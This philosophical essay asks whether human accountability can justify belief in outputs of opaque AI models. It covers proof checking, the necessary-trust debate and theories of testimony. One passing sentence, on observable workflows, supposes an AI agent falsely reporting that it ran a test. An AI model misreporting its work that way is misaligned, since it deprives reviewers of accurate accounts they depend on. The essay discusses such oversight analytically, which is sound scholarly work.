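On December 2, Anthropic posted a paper under the name of its model Claude, with no human author, that settles the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space, and it is bounded if it never stretches distances by more than some fixed factor. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a separable infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space must map some closed subspace, other than the whole space and the one containing only zero, into itself. The paper constructs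 an operator that does not. Antipov (2026) reports in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the proof is five pages long and has passed a machine check.

The check used Lean, a language in which people or AI systems can write a proof so that every step follows explicitly from axioms or earlier results. A small program called a kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any is invalid. A journal that follows the ICMJE rules could not list Claude as an author, because nobody can hold it accountable. But mathematicians have about as good a reason to believe the result as they have for any theorem.

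According to Duede and Davey, a check of this kind can give us knowledge of a proof from an opaque system. They start from the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1977 by reducing it to 1,834 cases, which a computer took more than a month to work through. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this made mathematics partly experimental, since anyone who believed the theorem was trusting computers to be reliable, as one trusts a laboratory instrument.

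Duede and Davey side with Tyler Burge, who disagreed. A mathematician writing a proof is entitled to rely on her memory of proving a lemma that morning unless she has some reason to doubt it. She doesn't test her memory first or mention it in her paper. Burge thought Appel and Haken could rely on their computer in the same way, because it did just what they would have done by hand and they understood exactly what it was doing. By contrast, a long record of success would give people some reason to believe a mathematical genius whose reasoning nobody could follow, but Duede and Davey don't count this as mathematical knowledge.

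A language model is like the genius, and a proof checker is like Appel and Haken's program. So Duede and Davey conclude that people who run the checker can know from its output that a theorem is true, even if the model that found the proof is completely opaque and the proof is too long for anyone to read. One example is Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean, and Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six checkers have accepted it. Reading it at ten seconds a line for 2,000 hours a year would take about 24 years.

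On either Burge's or Tymoczko's view, evidence that the checker was faulty would undermine the belief, so it makes sense to test the checker too. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an outside attempt to do this. The auditors rebuilt the proof's files and ran them through three separately written kernels. They confirmed that the proof had no placeholders for missing steps and used only Lean's three standard axioms.

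A kernel does not check whether the formal statement at the top of the file is the one that mathematicians care about. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI, or 13 percent, did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. This mistake is easy to make with the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had already found counterexamples in Banach spaces, a broader class that includes Hilbert spaces, so a file about Banach spaces could contain a valid proof of a known result. The auditors unfolded the definitions and confirmed that the statement was about Hilbert spaces.

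Somebody who understands the problem has to make this comparison. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the proof and improved its presentation, which gave readers an independent check on the argument and the stated result. That check is useful whether or not the researchers are accountable for the result. Outsiders don't have to take their word for it, because the files are public and anyone with the skill can repeat the audit. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), another algorithms paper that acknowledges help from OpenAI's models, also releases Lean files that readers can run.

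Some people are still accountable, though. Programmers wrote the kernels, and mathematicians wrote the shared library that defines terms such as "Hilbert space". Users of Lean depend on them much as users of thermometers depend on manufacturers in Goldberg's account. But these people are accountable for the tool and its definitions, and they may know nothing about invariant subspaces.

Schliesser is more pessimistic about checking. As AI solves the easier problems, Schliesser expects the remaining answers to take more skill and money to check, and any machines built to check them to be opaque too. This is a serious worry if one neural network checks another, but less so for a proof checker, because people can understand exactly what its kernel does at each step. Schliesser also describes Tao's concern that mathematicians learn a lot from searching for a proof, including from the dead ends,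 and miss this when AI takes them straight to the answer. A checker could confirm a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without helping anyone understand why the hypothesis is true.

### Which outputs are cheap to check

Few outputs are as easy to check as a formal proof. The effort required depends on the kind of output, and even a good check leaves some uncertainty.

| Output | How to check it | What the check can miss |
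|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Run a proof checker | The formal statement may not match the theorem |
| Computer code | Run it on test cases | It may fail on inputs that nobody tried |
| Citation | Find the source and read the passage | The source may be wrong |
| Claim that a bacterium needs an enzyme | Disable the gene and see whether the bacterium grows | The bacterium may behave differently in a patient |
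| Protein structure | Determine it by experiment | The protein may have other shapes |
| Forecast or risk score | Wait, and compare many predictions with what happened | The result comes too late for the person concerned |

A lawyer who signs a brief with AI-generated citations has little excuse for not looking them up, since each lookup takes a few minutes. The biologist's test takes longer, but much less time than the chemist's year of work, so it makes sense for her to do it before she publishes.

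Forecasts are much harder to check. If a model gives a 70 percent chance of rain and it stays dry, the model may still have been right. One can only check many forecasts together, and even a perfectly accurate forecaster who said "70 percent" on 100 separate days could easily see rain on as few as 61 of them or as many as 79. Checking forecasts together again tests the tool, and it doesn't show whether today's forecast is good.

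Acting on a risk score can make it impossible to check whether the score was right. If officials keep a prisoner in jail because COMPAS gives him a high score, nobody will find out whether he would have reoffended. They can compare scores with outcomes only for the people they release, who mostly have low scores. A similar problem arises when doctors treat patients because of a high risk score, which is one reason medicine relies on clinical trials.

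## Taking responsibility for a process nobody understands

A laboratory test or a proof checker lets people believe an output regardless of who produced it. But scientists can't check most of what they use, so they usually rely on their trust in the people who supplied it. Koskinen argues that this no longer works when scientists depend on AI models that nobody understands.

### Why scientists have to trust one another

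Suppose the biologist had tested her claim about the enzyme with a geneticist, who disabled the gene, and a statistician, who analysed the results. The biologist can't judge the statistics, and the statistician can't tell whether the geneticist disabled the right gene. None of them has the whole justification for the conclusion. John Hardwig, who started the modern discussion of such cases in 1985, argued that either only the team knows the result, or each member knows it despite relying on trust in colleagues in place of much of the evidence. Bruynseels, Asveld and van den Hoven (2025), in *Foundation models for research*, quote Hardwig's line that "those who do not trust cannot know".

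Hardwig's successors mostly use "trust" in the strong sense. The statistician could betray the biologist by inventing figures, and Karen Frost-Arnold points out that scientists who share unpublished work also have to trust their colleagues not to steal it. Torsten Wilholt adds that scientists depend on one another's value judgements. Suppose a pathologist sorts 1,000 tissue samples, 100 of which are cancerous. With a low threshold for calling a sample cancerous, she catches 95 of the cancers and raises 90 false alarms. With a high threshold, she catches 80 and raises 18. The high threshold produces 38 errors instead of 95, but the low one is better if missing a cancer is more than 4.8 times as bad as a false alarm. She can't determine from the samples how bad each kind of error is, so anyone who uses her results has to trust that she chose an acceptable threshold.

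Scientists have grounds to trust one another's findings because they train one another, review one another's papers and document their work so that other experts can check it later. But these controls also depend on people, since an editor has to trust that a reviewer read the paper carefully.

### Koskinen's argument

Koskinen calls the position of Hardwig and these successors the "necessary trust view" and accepts it. The trouble comes from combining it with essential opacity:

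1. In collaborative science, researchers depend on work that they cannot check themselves.
2. This dependence is acceptable only if they have good grounds for trusting whoever they depend on.
3. Only agents who can take responsibility for what they do are fit objects of trust.
4. Instruments are not such agents. So a researcher may rely on an instrument she doesn't understand only if somebody trustworthy does understand it and takes responsibility for it.
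5. Nobody understands how an essentially opaque AI model reaches its results.
6. So nobody can take full, informed responsibility for the model, and relying on it doesn't meet the condition in step 4.

Step 4 extends the ordinary idea that someone who drives across a bridge trusts its engineers and builders rather than the bridge. Similarly, a biologist who knows nothing about optics can use a microscope because its designers know how it works and can answer for their choices.

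Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of how AI-based science fits with the need for trust. Koskinen thinks Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism describes what scientists do fairly well, but doesn't distinguish trust from reliance and leaves out who is responsible. This doesn't lead Koskinen to conclude that scientists should give up AI, and Koskinen agrees with Duede that opacity does no harm when a model only suggests hypotheses.

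### The scientist and the model as one agent

Perhaps the scientist and the model together form an *extended agent*. The scientist would then answer for the whole, including the part she can't follow, much as she answers for conclusions she reached by processes in her own brain. Koskinen considers three accounts of how people and instruments work together.

Ronald Giere noted that many people and machines are needed to get knowledge from the Hubble Space Telescope, but he held that only the people are agents, because only they can deserve praise or blame. Somebody has the job of making sure each piece of equipment works. This arrangement fits the necessary trust view well, but nobody can have the job of understanding an essentially opaque model. Scientists who use its results anyway treat it as what Koskinen calls a quasi-agent. They depend on it as they would on a colleague, but can't hold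 it responsible.

Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow extended agents, provided that the human part is in a position to respond if something goes wrong. A scientist would notice if an image classifier labelled a seagull a toaster, but could miss less obvious mistakes. Suppose 10 of 100 answers from the biologist's model are wrong, but only 2 look absurd to her. If she throws those 2 out, 8 of the remaining 98 are still wrong. She knows that the model made at least 2 mistakes in those 100 answers, but not that it made 10.

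Andy Clark rejects the monitoring requirement. People don't monitor their own memories and often have no idea how memory works, so Clark sees no reason to demand more of a notebook or a computer that has become part of someone's mind. This view seems to suit opaque AI best, but Koskinen has several objections. Clark expects people to take care when they first adopt a tool, but a scientist can't learn how an opaque model works then either. Clark and David Chalmers also require the user to accept the tool's information more or less automatically, which careful scientists don't do with AI. And researchers don't automatically trust even human memory. Historians, for example, won't accept a recollection as evidence without question.

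Calling the biologist and her model one agent doesn't help the chemist much. The chemist still has to ask how often this agent is right about enzymes, and the biologist is no better able to answer than before. Pritchard (2026) has since argued, in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, that generative AI is an "unsafe" source of information, and that trusting it therefore doesn't lead to knowledge. (Epistemologists call a belief safe, roughly, if it could not easily have been false.) If that is the problem, a responsible human solves it only by making errors less likely.

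### Two meanings of taking responsibility

Peters (2024) argues in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* that Koskinen's problem is smaller than it looks. Many of the AI systems that scientists use, such as decision trees and linear regression, are transparent. When the data are well-chosen, meaningful measurements, these simple models often do about as well as neural networks. The problem remains in cases like the biologist's, where a simple model probably couldn't answer the question.

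For those cases, Peters distinguishes two things that taking responsibility for a system might require:

- *Full understanding.* The person knows all the epistemically relevant elements of the computation that produces the system's outputs.
- *Control.* The person can design, monitor and control the system so that its processing follows accepted procedures and is reliable.

Koskinen's step from 5 to 6 needs the first meaning. If control is enough, the developers of an opaque network can take responsibility for it, because they choose its training data, test it and restrict what it does. Peters also worries that the stronger requirement gives developers an excuse. A company could say that it can't be responsible for what its product does because nobody understands the product.

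Peters gives two examples to show that taking responsibility for a process doesn't require fully understanding it. The first is a three-year-old boy. His parents don't fully understand why he behaves as he does, and his brain is more complex than any existing AI system. But if he damages someone's property, his parents are responsible, morally and usually legally.

People can be responsible for the conduct of something they don't understand, as parents can be for their son's. But that responsibility means paying for the damage he does, and perhaps answering for having supervised him badly. It gives nobody a reason to believe what he says. Suppose he says there is a fox in the garden. His mother might vouch for this because he has been right about foxes before, or because she looked out of the window. If she said only that she was legally liable for him, the neighbours would have no more reason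 than before to believe him.

The second example is closer to science. Koskinen accepts that researchers are partly opaque to themselves. If taking responsibility for an output required knowing everything relevant to how it came about, no researcher could take responsibility for her own work. Peters calls this absurd, and the example does seem to rule out full understanding of the process as a general condition for taking responsibility.

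Koskinen had already answered part of this problem by separating how scientists reach a claim from how they justify it. No matter how a biologist came to suspect that bacteria need a certain enzyme to grow, she can publish a photograph showing that bacteria without the gene for it failed to grow. Her colleagues can examine the photograph and repeat the experiment. When a model's answer is the only support for a claim, they may have no such evidence to examine.

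Peters replies that researchers often can't give a fully independent justification either. They offer a plausible reconstruction of their reasoning, which may leave out what actually led them to their conclusion, and other scientists accept it if it fits the data. But those scientists can inspect the data and accept the reconstruction largely on that basis, which weakens the parallel with AI. The parallel is strongest for skills such as reading scans, which depend heavily on an expert's trained judgement.

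### Reasons that other people can check

Koskinen's 2024 reply, which Peters (2024) quotes at length in *Living with Uncertainty*, separates moral and legal responsibility from *informed epistemic responsibility*, the kind the necessary trust view requires. Developers can be morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for building a tool for which they can't take informed epistemic responsibility. So a company can't escape blame by pointing out that its product is opaque. The distinction also deals with the three-year-old, whose parents have only moral and legal responsibility.

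According to the reply, informed responsibility requires someone who can describe on request the basis of a classification and the criteria for individual decisions. Without such a person, a scientist can't be sure that the value judgements built into a tool are acceptable. For example, a neural network that sorts tissue samples may be worse at recognising one rare cancer than another, even though nobody decided that missing the first mattered less.

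Peters asks how a human expert could meet this demand. A neuroradiologist who makes a preliminary diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease might point to amyloid plaques (protein deposits) on the scan. She might add that she trained on thousands of scans and that her earlier classifications were highly accurate. Peters thinks an opaque model can in principle come with the same sort of reasons. Its developers can report its training and accuracy, and explainable AI methods can show what influenced a particular output. One such method, SHAP, estimates how much each input feature contributed.

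Explanations of this kind can be wrong, but developers can test them by hiding the highlighted part of an image to see whether the model does worse, or by comparing the results of several methods. If SHAP shows that a patient's sex strongly affects a classification that shouldn't depend on it, developers can change the features, retrain the model and run the analysis again.

These methods make Koskinen's demand for public reasons easier to meet in medical imaging, because another radiologist can look at the highlighted region and see whether it contains plaques. They help the biologist much less. A method that highlights words in her question might show that the name of the bacterium influenced the model's answer, but that is no reason to think the bacterium needs the enzyme. Only two of the neuroradiologist's three reasons would have a useful counterpart in her case, a record of accuracy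 and a description of the training, and the record is much more informative.

Testing can also reveal some of the hidden value judgements. If the developers count missed cancers separately for each type, they can find out that the network does badly on the rare type and decide whether that is acceptable. They can do this without knowing why it happens, but only if they think to count by type.

Peters holds that trust in developers requires more than reliability. Experts have to verify and validate the model, and the developers must design it together with scientists, keep monitoring and constraining it, and supply explanations that are understandable and faithful enough for the purpose. No list of conditions will remove all uncertainty, and Peters says the same of ordinary science, where evidence is always incomplete and a careful researcher can still be wrong. Trust and responsibility should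 therefore vary in degree with how much uncertainty is left. AI-based research could then be trustworthy, though somewhat less so than research by humans alone.

The view that responsibility comes in degrees is more plausible than an all-or-nothing view. A developer who has tested a model on 2,000 bacteria can speak for it with more authority than one who has tested it on 20, and both can speak with more authority than one who hasn't tested it. But the difference in how much responsibility they can take comes from the tests. Signing the same statement would not make all three equally responsible in the sense that matters to Peters.

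### Trusting the people who ran the tests

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, replies more directly to Koskinen. The counterexample is AlphaFold2, whose accuracy independent assessors measured in a blind contest, although nobody understands everything the network learned in training. Ortmann argues that relying on such a system doesn't require trusting someone who understands it, only that people have compellingly established its reliability for the context in question. Trust is still needed, because trustworthy researchers must have carried out the evaluation properly.

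In effect, Ortmann replaces the person who understands the instrument with people who know how well it works. The chemist who uses a predicted structure has to trust the contest's organisers not to leak the answers, and the laboratories not to invent their measurements. This is trust in the strong sense, because these people could betray her. But they can take informed responsibility for what they did, because comparing a predicted structure with a measured one isn't opaque. They can explain each step, and others can repeat it.

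Scientists who work with these tools seem to hold a similar view. Mihai (2026), in *AI Is Changing Science*, reports that Nobel laureates on a panel in Lindau, including AlphaFold's John Jumper, said trust comes from old-fashioned testing.

Ortmann's argument doesn't cover everything in Koskinen's necessary trust view. Testers measure what they choose to measure, so they may miss a value-laden pattern of errors. Even so, Ortmann seems right about what a user needs in order to believe a prediction. If the assessors have measured a tool's errors on cases like hers, a full explanation of the network would mainly help her judge new kinds of cases.

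*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* grants that reliability may be enough for knowledge but objects that science also aims at human understanding. Scientists can depend on a human expert because they can question and contest the expert, whereas an output that no human understands leaves a gap in the community's understanding. The paper proposes labeling such findings as verified but not yet understood, and giving priority to explaining them. This is a reasonable policy for science, but the chemist could still believe a finding labeled this way.

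Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, attacks Koskinen's argument much earlier, at step 2. In Machery's sense, trusting a scientist means assuming that she has good reasons for what she reports, while relying on her means assuming only that she is able to have good reasons and is trying to. Even the best hitters in baseball miss more often than they hit, so a manager shouldn't bet on any of them to hit the next ball, but he can use their statistics to justify putting them in the team. Similarly, a senior scientist who discovers that a junior colleague has been making up data can still rely on collaborators, provided she has good indicators of their competence and intentions.

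Machery may be right that science could survive without trust, but the chemist needs more than Machery's account gives her. Machery accepts that someone who merely relies on a source believes only that what it says might be true. That is enough to justify trying a small experiment. In the earlier example, though, the chemist should spend her year on the enzyme only if the claim is more than about 91 percent likely to be true, and she needs something like the manager's statistics to know whether it is. Machery's account also doesn't extend easily to AI, because it requires the source to be trying to get things right.

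Bruynseels and colleagues keep the distinction between trusting people and relying on models to make clear who is responsible. But they point out that a large scientific model depends on trust in a way that a thermometer does not. Its developers trained it on results from a huge number of experiments by scientists who had trusted one another and decided which earlier results to believe. If some of those results were fraudulent, the model may repeat them, and the user can't tell which scientists she is depending on.

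Two other papers propose substitutes for the accountability that AI systems lack. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) calls for AI agents that are competent, make falsifiable claims and have the virtues people expect of human informants. Honesty in a model would be valuable, but users would have to get evidence of it from tests. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) proposes observable workflows, which constrain AI agents roughly as reputation and sanctions constrain researchers. A record of which files an agent opened and which tests it ran would let a reviewer catch an agent that never ran the test it reported, but it wouldn't by itself show that the agent drew the right conclusion from a test it did run.

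### What responsibility depends on

Peters' weaker meaning is the more promising one for anyone who hopes that a signature can make up for opacity, since people can meet it without understanding the model. But it makes responsibility depend on reliability:

1. Someone can take responsibility for an opaque system, in the weaker sense, only if she can design, monitor and control it so that it is reliable.
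2. She can't do this unless she has some way to find out how reliable it is.
3. So if she can take responsibility, she already has a way to find out how reliable the system is.
4. So taking responsibility can't replace having one.

The second premise is the one open to question. Perhaps a developer could make a system reliable by following good procedures, without measuring the result, much as engineers build a bridge to a design that has worked many times. But the engineers' procedures justify confidence only because people have found out how earlier bridges held up. Nobody has a comparable record for training networks to answer questions about rare bacteria, where the same procedure might produce a model that does well on one family and badly on another.

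The argument doesn't show that the person has used her means of finding out. A developer with a laboratory, a budget and 500 suitable bacteria can monitor the model even if she never tests it on any of them. If that ability were enough, she could take responsibility for a model she knew almost nothing about. The chemist should therefore ask what tests the developer ran and what they found. The developer can publish any results she has.

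Even if "taking responsibility" has the stronger meaning, a signature can't replace evidence of reliability. If taking responsibility requires full understanding, nobody can take responsibility for an essentially opaque model. The only kind of responsibility that requires neither understanding nor control is a promise to accept the blame or pay the costs, and that promise is not evidence for the claim about the enzyme.

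The biologist is also badly placed to meet the weaker standard, because she didn't build the model and can't retrain it. She may not even be able to examine it. Bruynseels and colleagues note that Google DeepMind withheld AlphaFold 3's source code for six months after releasing the model. But she can control how she uses it. She can choose which questions to ask, test a sample of the answers, and refuse to publish an answer she hasn't checked.

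Researchers already do some of this. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), participants described their thinking as they worked with AI tools. They couldn't establish where the outputs came from, so they checked them by hand, looked for signs that a source was credible, restricted what they asked for and kept the tools to lower-stakes tasks. Looking for signs of credibility is the weakest of these precautions, since a false claim can come with a respectable citation. Checking by hand gives the biologist a reason to offer when the chemist asks why she believes the claim.

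## Testimony: accepting a person's word for an AI output

But the chemist may never ask. People usually believe what others tell them without hearing the reasons, whether about the time, last night's match or the result of an experiment. Philosophers call this *testimony*. Signing a claim means publicly giving one's word for it. So if the biologist's word can justify the chemist's beliefs about bacteria, perhaps it can also justify her in believing something the biologist got from a model.

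### Evidence or assurance

There are two main accounts of why we are justified in believing what people tell us. On the first, a person's statement is evidence, much as a thermometer's reading is. If a friend who is a sports reporter tells you that your team won, you are justified in believing her because she is nearly always right about such things.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two camps on how much the hearer has to know about the speaker. Reductionists, following David Hume, think the hearer needs her own reasons to believe that the speaker is reliable. Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, think she may believe a speaker unless she has some reason for doubt. Reductionism seems too strict for a traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel, and non-reductionism too lenient for someone reading an anonymous blog. Jennifer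 Lackey combines the two views. She thinks the hearer needs some reason to trust the speaker, though it can be fairly weak, and the speaker must actually be reliable.

The second account is the *assurance view*. Moran's (2005) *Getting Told and Being Believed* distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. When a speaker tells somebody something, she openly takes responsibility for its truth, which makes her statement a reason to believe it. Assurance theorists deny that this reason is evidence. A fingerprint on a counter is evidence that someone was there whether or not he meant to leave it, whereas an assurance supports a claim only because the speaker intends it to.

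Moran's view gives the most direct philosophical support for the idea that accountability can justify belief. If it is right, the biologist gives the chemist a reason to believe the claim about the enzyme just by accepting responsibility for it.

Hinchman (2005) develops this idea in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, arguing that to tell someone something is to invite him to trust you. The speaker intends him to gain a reason for belief simply by recognising the invitation. Suppose a man obviously wants to know the time, and a woman tells him that it's noon. If he gives her word no weight, he slights her by turning down her invitation. Someone who overhears her can ignore what she said without slighting her. The man doesn't slight her either if he doubts only her watch because he saw her bang it against a lamp-post. In the same way, the chemist could doubt the model without slighting the biologist.

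The speaker takes on a duty in return. If somebody challenges the listener, he can ask her for a reason, and if she has none, she has misled him. Hinchman gives the example of Stephen, who is returning with Anna from a visit to her parents and wants her to realise that she was cruel to her mother. Rather than tell her, he muses aloud that some of the remarks seemed a bit cruel, as if she were overhearing a private thought. She may come to believe it, but she can't demand that he justify it, as she could if he had told her.

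The invitation is not enough by itself, though. In Hinchman's account, trust justifies a belief only if the speaker is worthy of trust on the subject and there is no evidence against her that the hearer ought to have. The hearer doesn't need evidence in her favour. Hinchman compares this to relying on one's own memory. Like Goldman, he thinks memory can justify a belief without evidence that it is reliable, provided that it is reliable.

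### Lackey's dilemma

Lackey's main objection uses an eavesdropper. Your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears without either of you noticing. Only you have received an assurance. But you and Evelyn are equally good at judging what people say, know the same things about your friend, and have no reason to doubt her. It is hard to see how your belief could be better justified than Evelyn's.

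The same could happen with the biologist's paper. Hinchman counts the readers of a journal among the people an author may be telling something, so the chemist who reads the paper receives an assurance. Suppose a rival, whom the biologist is not addressing, finds the final draft on a train. If 90 of every 100 claims the biologist writes up are true, the rival has as good a reason as the chemist to believe that the bacterium needs the enzyme. Hinchman notes that people sometimes find an overheard remark more convincing than one addressed to them. This may be because an eavesdropper only needs evidence that the speaker is trustworthy, whereas the person addressed also has to accept a relationship of trust with her.

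Lackey presents assurance theorists with a dilemma. If assurance is only a relationship between speaker and hearer, such as an invitation and its acceptance, it has no bearing on whether the claim is true, so it can't justify believing the claim. If assurance theorists add that the speaker must be reliable, her statement does bear on the truth, but it does so because of her reliability, which also supports the eavesdropper's belief.

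Schmitt raises similar objections in *The Assurance View of Testimony*. On Schmitt's reading, Moran thinks that a speaker who accepts responsibility gives the hearer a reason to believe, but that whether the reason is good depends on background conditions, including the speaker's sincerity and whether she did what she should have done to find out the truth. This concedes a lot, because the chemist would have a reason as soon as the biologist accepted responsibility but could not tell whether it was a good one without knowing what the biologist had done to check the claim.

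Moran compares assuring someone of something to making a promise, but Schmitt finds differences between the two. If a neighbour promises to weed your garden, you have a good reason to plan on it even if he made the promise carelessly, because he is still bound by it. A careless assurance that it rained in Portland, however, gives you no good reason to believe that it did. Even the most half-hearted promise also binds as firmly as an emphatic one, while a hesitant statement gives the hearer less reason to believe it than a confident one.

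One reply from assurance theorists is that Evelyn can be justified too, but on a different basis. On Hinchman's account, she must reason from evidence that the speaker is trustworthy, whereas you may simply trust the speaker. This would matter if neither of you knew anything about the speaker, because then only you could be justified. But the speaker's claims are true equally often whether a person is told them or overhears them, so if you and Evelyn were both deciding whether to bet on one, you should both accept the same odds.

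Another reply is that only you can complain to the speaker if the shop turns out to be closed. That is a real difference, and perhaps the assurance view works best as a description of what speakers owe their hearers. The chemist can demand an explanation from the biologist, and the rival can't. But the rival lacks only this right to complain, which has no bearing on whether the claim about the bacterium is true.

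Hinchman (2014), in *Assurance and Warrant*, concedes that earlier versions of the view had not adequately explained how justification depends on whom the speaker addresses, which made it natural to suspect that the personal element is merely psychological. The paper tries to supply that explanation. Faulkner (2021), in *The Presumption of Assurance*, argues that trust gives people reasons to believe, and that it involves presumptions that must be true for the justification to be connected to the truth. In the chemist's case, one such presumption is surely that the biologist has some way of knowing whether the bacterium needs the enzyme. If the biologist has only asked an untested model, that presumption is false.

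### Can a model testify?

Even if assurances could justify beliefs, a model might be unable to give them. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) identifies three assumptions behind the common view that only people can testify. A testifier must intend to tell somebody something, others must be able to assess her as rational and responsible, and they must be able to trust her in the strong sense. On the usual view, an AI system meets none of these conditions. Goldberg points out that when a computer gives us false information, we blame the programmer or the way we used it, not the computer.

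People can still learn things from machines. Elizabeth Fricker calls automated railway station announcements "fake testimony", but she accepts that a passenger who finds out they are automated still has a good basis for believing them.

*Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka, 2024) describes Billy Wheeler's dissenting view that some machines can testify because they can deceive people or withhold information when the situation calls for it. This doesn't help an assurance theorist, because a model that can deceive the biologist still can't owe her an explanation for doing so.

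Freiman proposes a separate category. Philosophers usually discuss beliefs based on instruments in terms of signs, such as the position of a needle, and beliefs based on testimony in terms of a person's words. If a driver believes a navigation system that says a road is closed, the belief comes from a sentence, but not from a person. Freiman first called such beliefs *technology-based*, and later introduced the term *AI-testimony* for outputs that meet three conditions:

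- The output states a proposition, or people can infer one from it.
- An AI system generated the proposition, and an algorithm delivered it without direct human involvement. A defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction doesn't qualify, and neither does a phone that reads out a text message from one's brother.
- Receiving the output is similar, to some degree, to hearing or reading a person's words.

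This category describes where a belief came from but not when it is justified. Freiman's definition of knowledge from AI-testimony adds that the proposition must be true, but it doesn't require the system to be reliable. Taken literally, it would mean the biologist knows that the bacterium needs the enzyme even if the model's output was correct only by luck. Freiman leaves the question of how responsibility is distributed among the people behind the system to future work.

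Others doubt that a new category is the best solution. Iizuka distinguishes users who accept an output at face value, and so treat the system as a testifier, from users who interpret it first, and so treat it as an instrument. Bell's *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) proposes leaving the concept of testimony unchanged and reasoning about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, while keeping track of the differences. That seems useful, for example when choosing between two AI systems that disagree. But the comparison fails for questions about accountability, because a human testifier can answer for what she says and an AI system cannot.

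### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, think that the lack of an accountable speaker is itself a problem for anyone who wants to believe a machine. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means taking on a responsibility to justify it to others. Brandom imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" at red things. The parrot may be a good detector of red, but it makes no claim, because it has no idea what follows from something being red and can't answer for what it squawks. Sparrow and Flenady think the same is true of an AI system's outputs. They argue that unless a human vouches for the machine, its outputs are "evidentially worthless".

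A person who vouches for an AI output can turn it into a claim that other people can use to justify their own beliefs. She doesn't have to understand how the machine works, and it may be enough that she has observed its reliability over time and that her peers respect her judgement. But she remains responsible for the claim. If somebody disputes it, pointing out that it came from a machine may excuse her, but it doesn't justify what she said.

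"Evidentially worthless" goes too far. Brandom himself allows that people can infer from a reliable parrot's squawk that there is something red nearby. Suppose the chemist checks the model's answers for 200 related bacteria against laboratory results and finds that 190 are right. She then has good evidence that its next answer is right, though nobody has vouched for it. Sparrow and Flenady might say that she is now vouching for it herself, but then vouching only means accepting responsibility for her own belief, and the 190 correct answers justify that belief.

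Their account is more convincing about who should vouch. The biologist needs some way to tell whether the model is working properly, and the community may withdraw its approval if it later decides that relying on the model was irresponsible. Sparrow and Flenady also warn against holding people responsible for outputs they never agreed to vouch for or couldn't have assessed.

Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* describes a related gap in conversation. A person who tells a friend that the bank is open on Sundays owes it to that friend in particular to have a good reason for saying so, but a chatbot that gives the same answer can't owe anybody anything. Many philosophers solve this by treating the company as the real speaker and the chatbot as its proxy. Löhr accepts this when someone orders chocolate through Amazon's Alexa, since the contract is with Amazon. But if a future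 Alexa that learns from its user wrongly says that the sun is shining, or fails to turn on the oven at six, Amazon can reply that the device is working as advertised and still has to learn, and that nobody at the company controls what it says.

Löhr argues that if neither the company nor the chatbot is responsible, then either chatbots don't really speak or we must broaden our concept of responsibility to cover them, and Löhr prefers to broaden it. However, the example depends on Amazon having warned its customers about the mistakes. If a company advertised its chatbot as an accurate source of weather reports, it would be much harder to say that the company owed its customers nothing for a false report. Holding chatbots responsible also would not make their answers more accurate.

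When the biologist publishes a model's claim, she is accountable for it. She doesn't control what the model outputs, but she chose this sentence and published it, so she is the speaker and need not be treated as a proxy. If the chemist had asked the model directly, she might have had nobody to complain to. Any other benefit to the chemist depends on what the biologist did between reading the output and publishing it.

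### Passing on more than the speaker has

Suppose the biologist did nothing in between, and so isn't justified in believing the claim herself. Could she still justify the chemist in believing it? Many philosophers hold that testimony only transmits knowledge, so a hearer can know something by being told it only if the speaker knows it too. They compare testimony to memory, since I can't know something today by remembering it if I never knew it before.

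Lackey's best-known counterexample is about Stella, a creationist teacher who doesn't believe that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. But she has read the textbooks and teaches their account to her class of nine-year-olds. The pupils believe her, and Lackey thinks they come to know something about evolution that Stella doesn't know, because she doesn't believe it.

In another of Lackey's cases, the speaker believes the claim but shouldn't. An optometrist wrongly tells Persia that her eye drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours. She ignores the warning, sees a badger in the car park, and tells her friend Fred. Persia isn't justified in believing there was a badger, because she had good reason to distrust her eyes. But Fred knows nothing about the warning and has good reason to think Persia reliable, so Lackey thinks he can know there was a badger.

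A biologist who privately thinks that AI models are useless could be in Stella's position. Suppose the model is right about 95 of every 100 enzymes like this one, and she copies its answers correctly 99 times in 100. About 94 of every 100 claims that reach the chemist will then be true, whether or not she believes them. If the model is right only half the time, her conviction won't make the claims more reliable. So a signer can perhaps give a recipient a justification that she lacks herself, but it comes from the reliability of the model and of her copying. Hinchman similarly allows that a reliable speaker may entitle a hearer to a belief that the speaker isn't entitled to.

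Someone who thinks that testimony only transmits knowledge could reply that Stella's pupils get their knowledge from the people who wrote the textbooks, with Stella as a messenger. But if the AI model's answer is new, nobody earlier in the chain knew it, so the biologist has no knowledge to pass on. On this view, she or somebody else must first find out whether the answer is true, for example by testing the enzyme in the laboratory.

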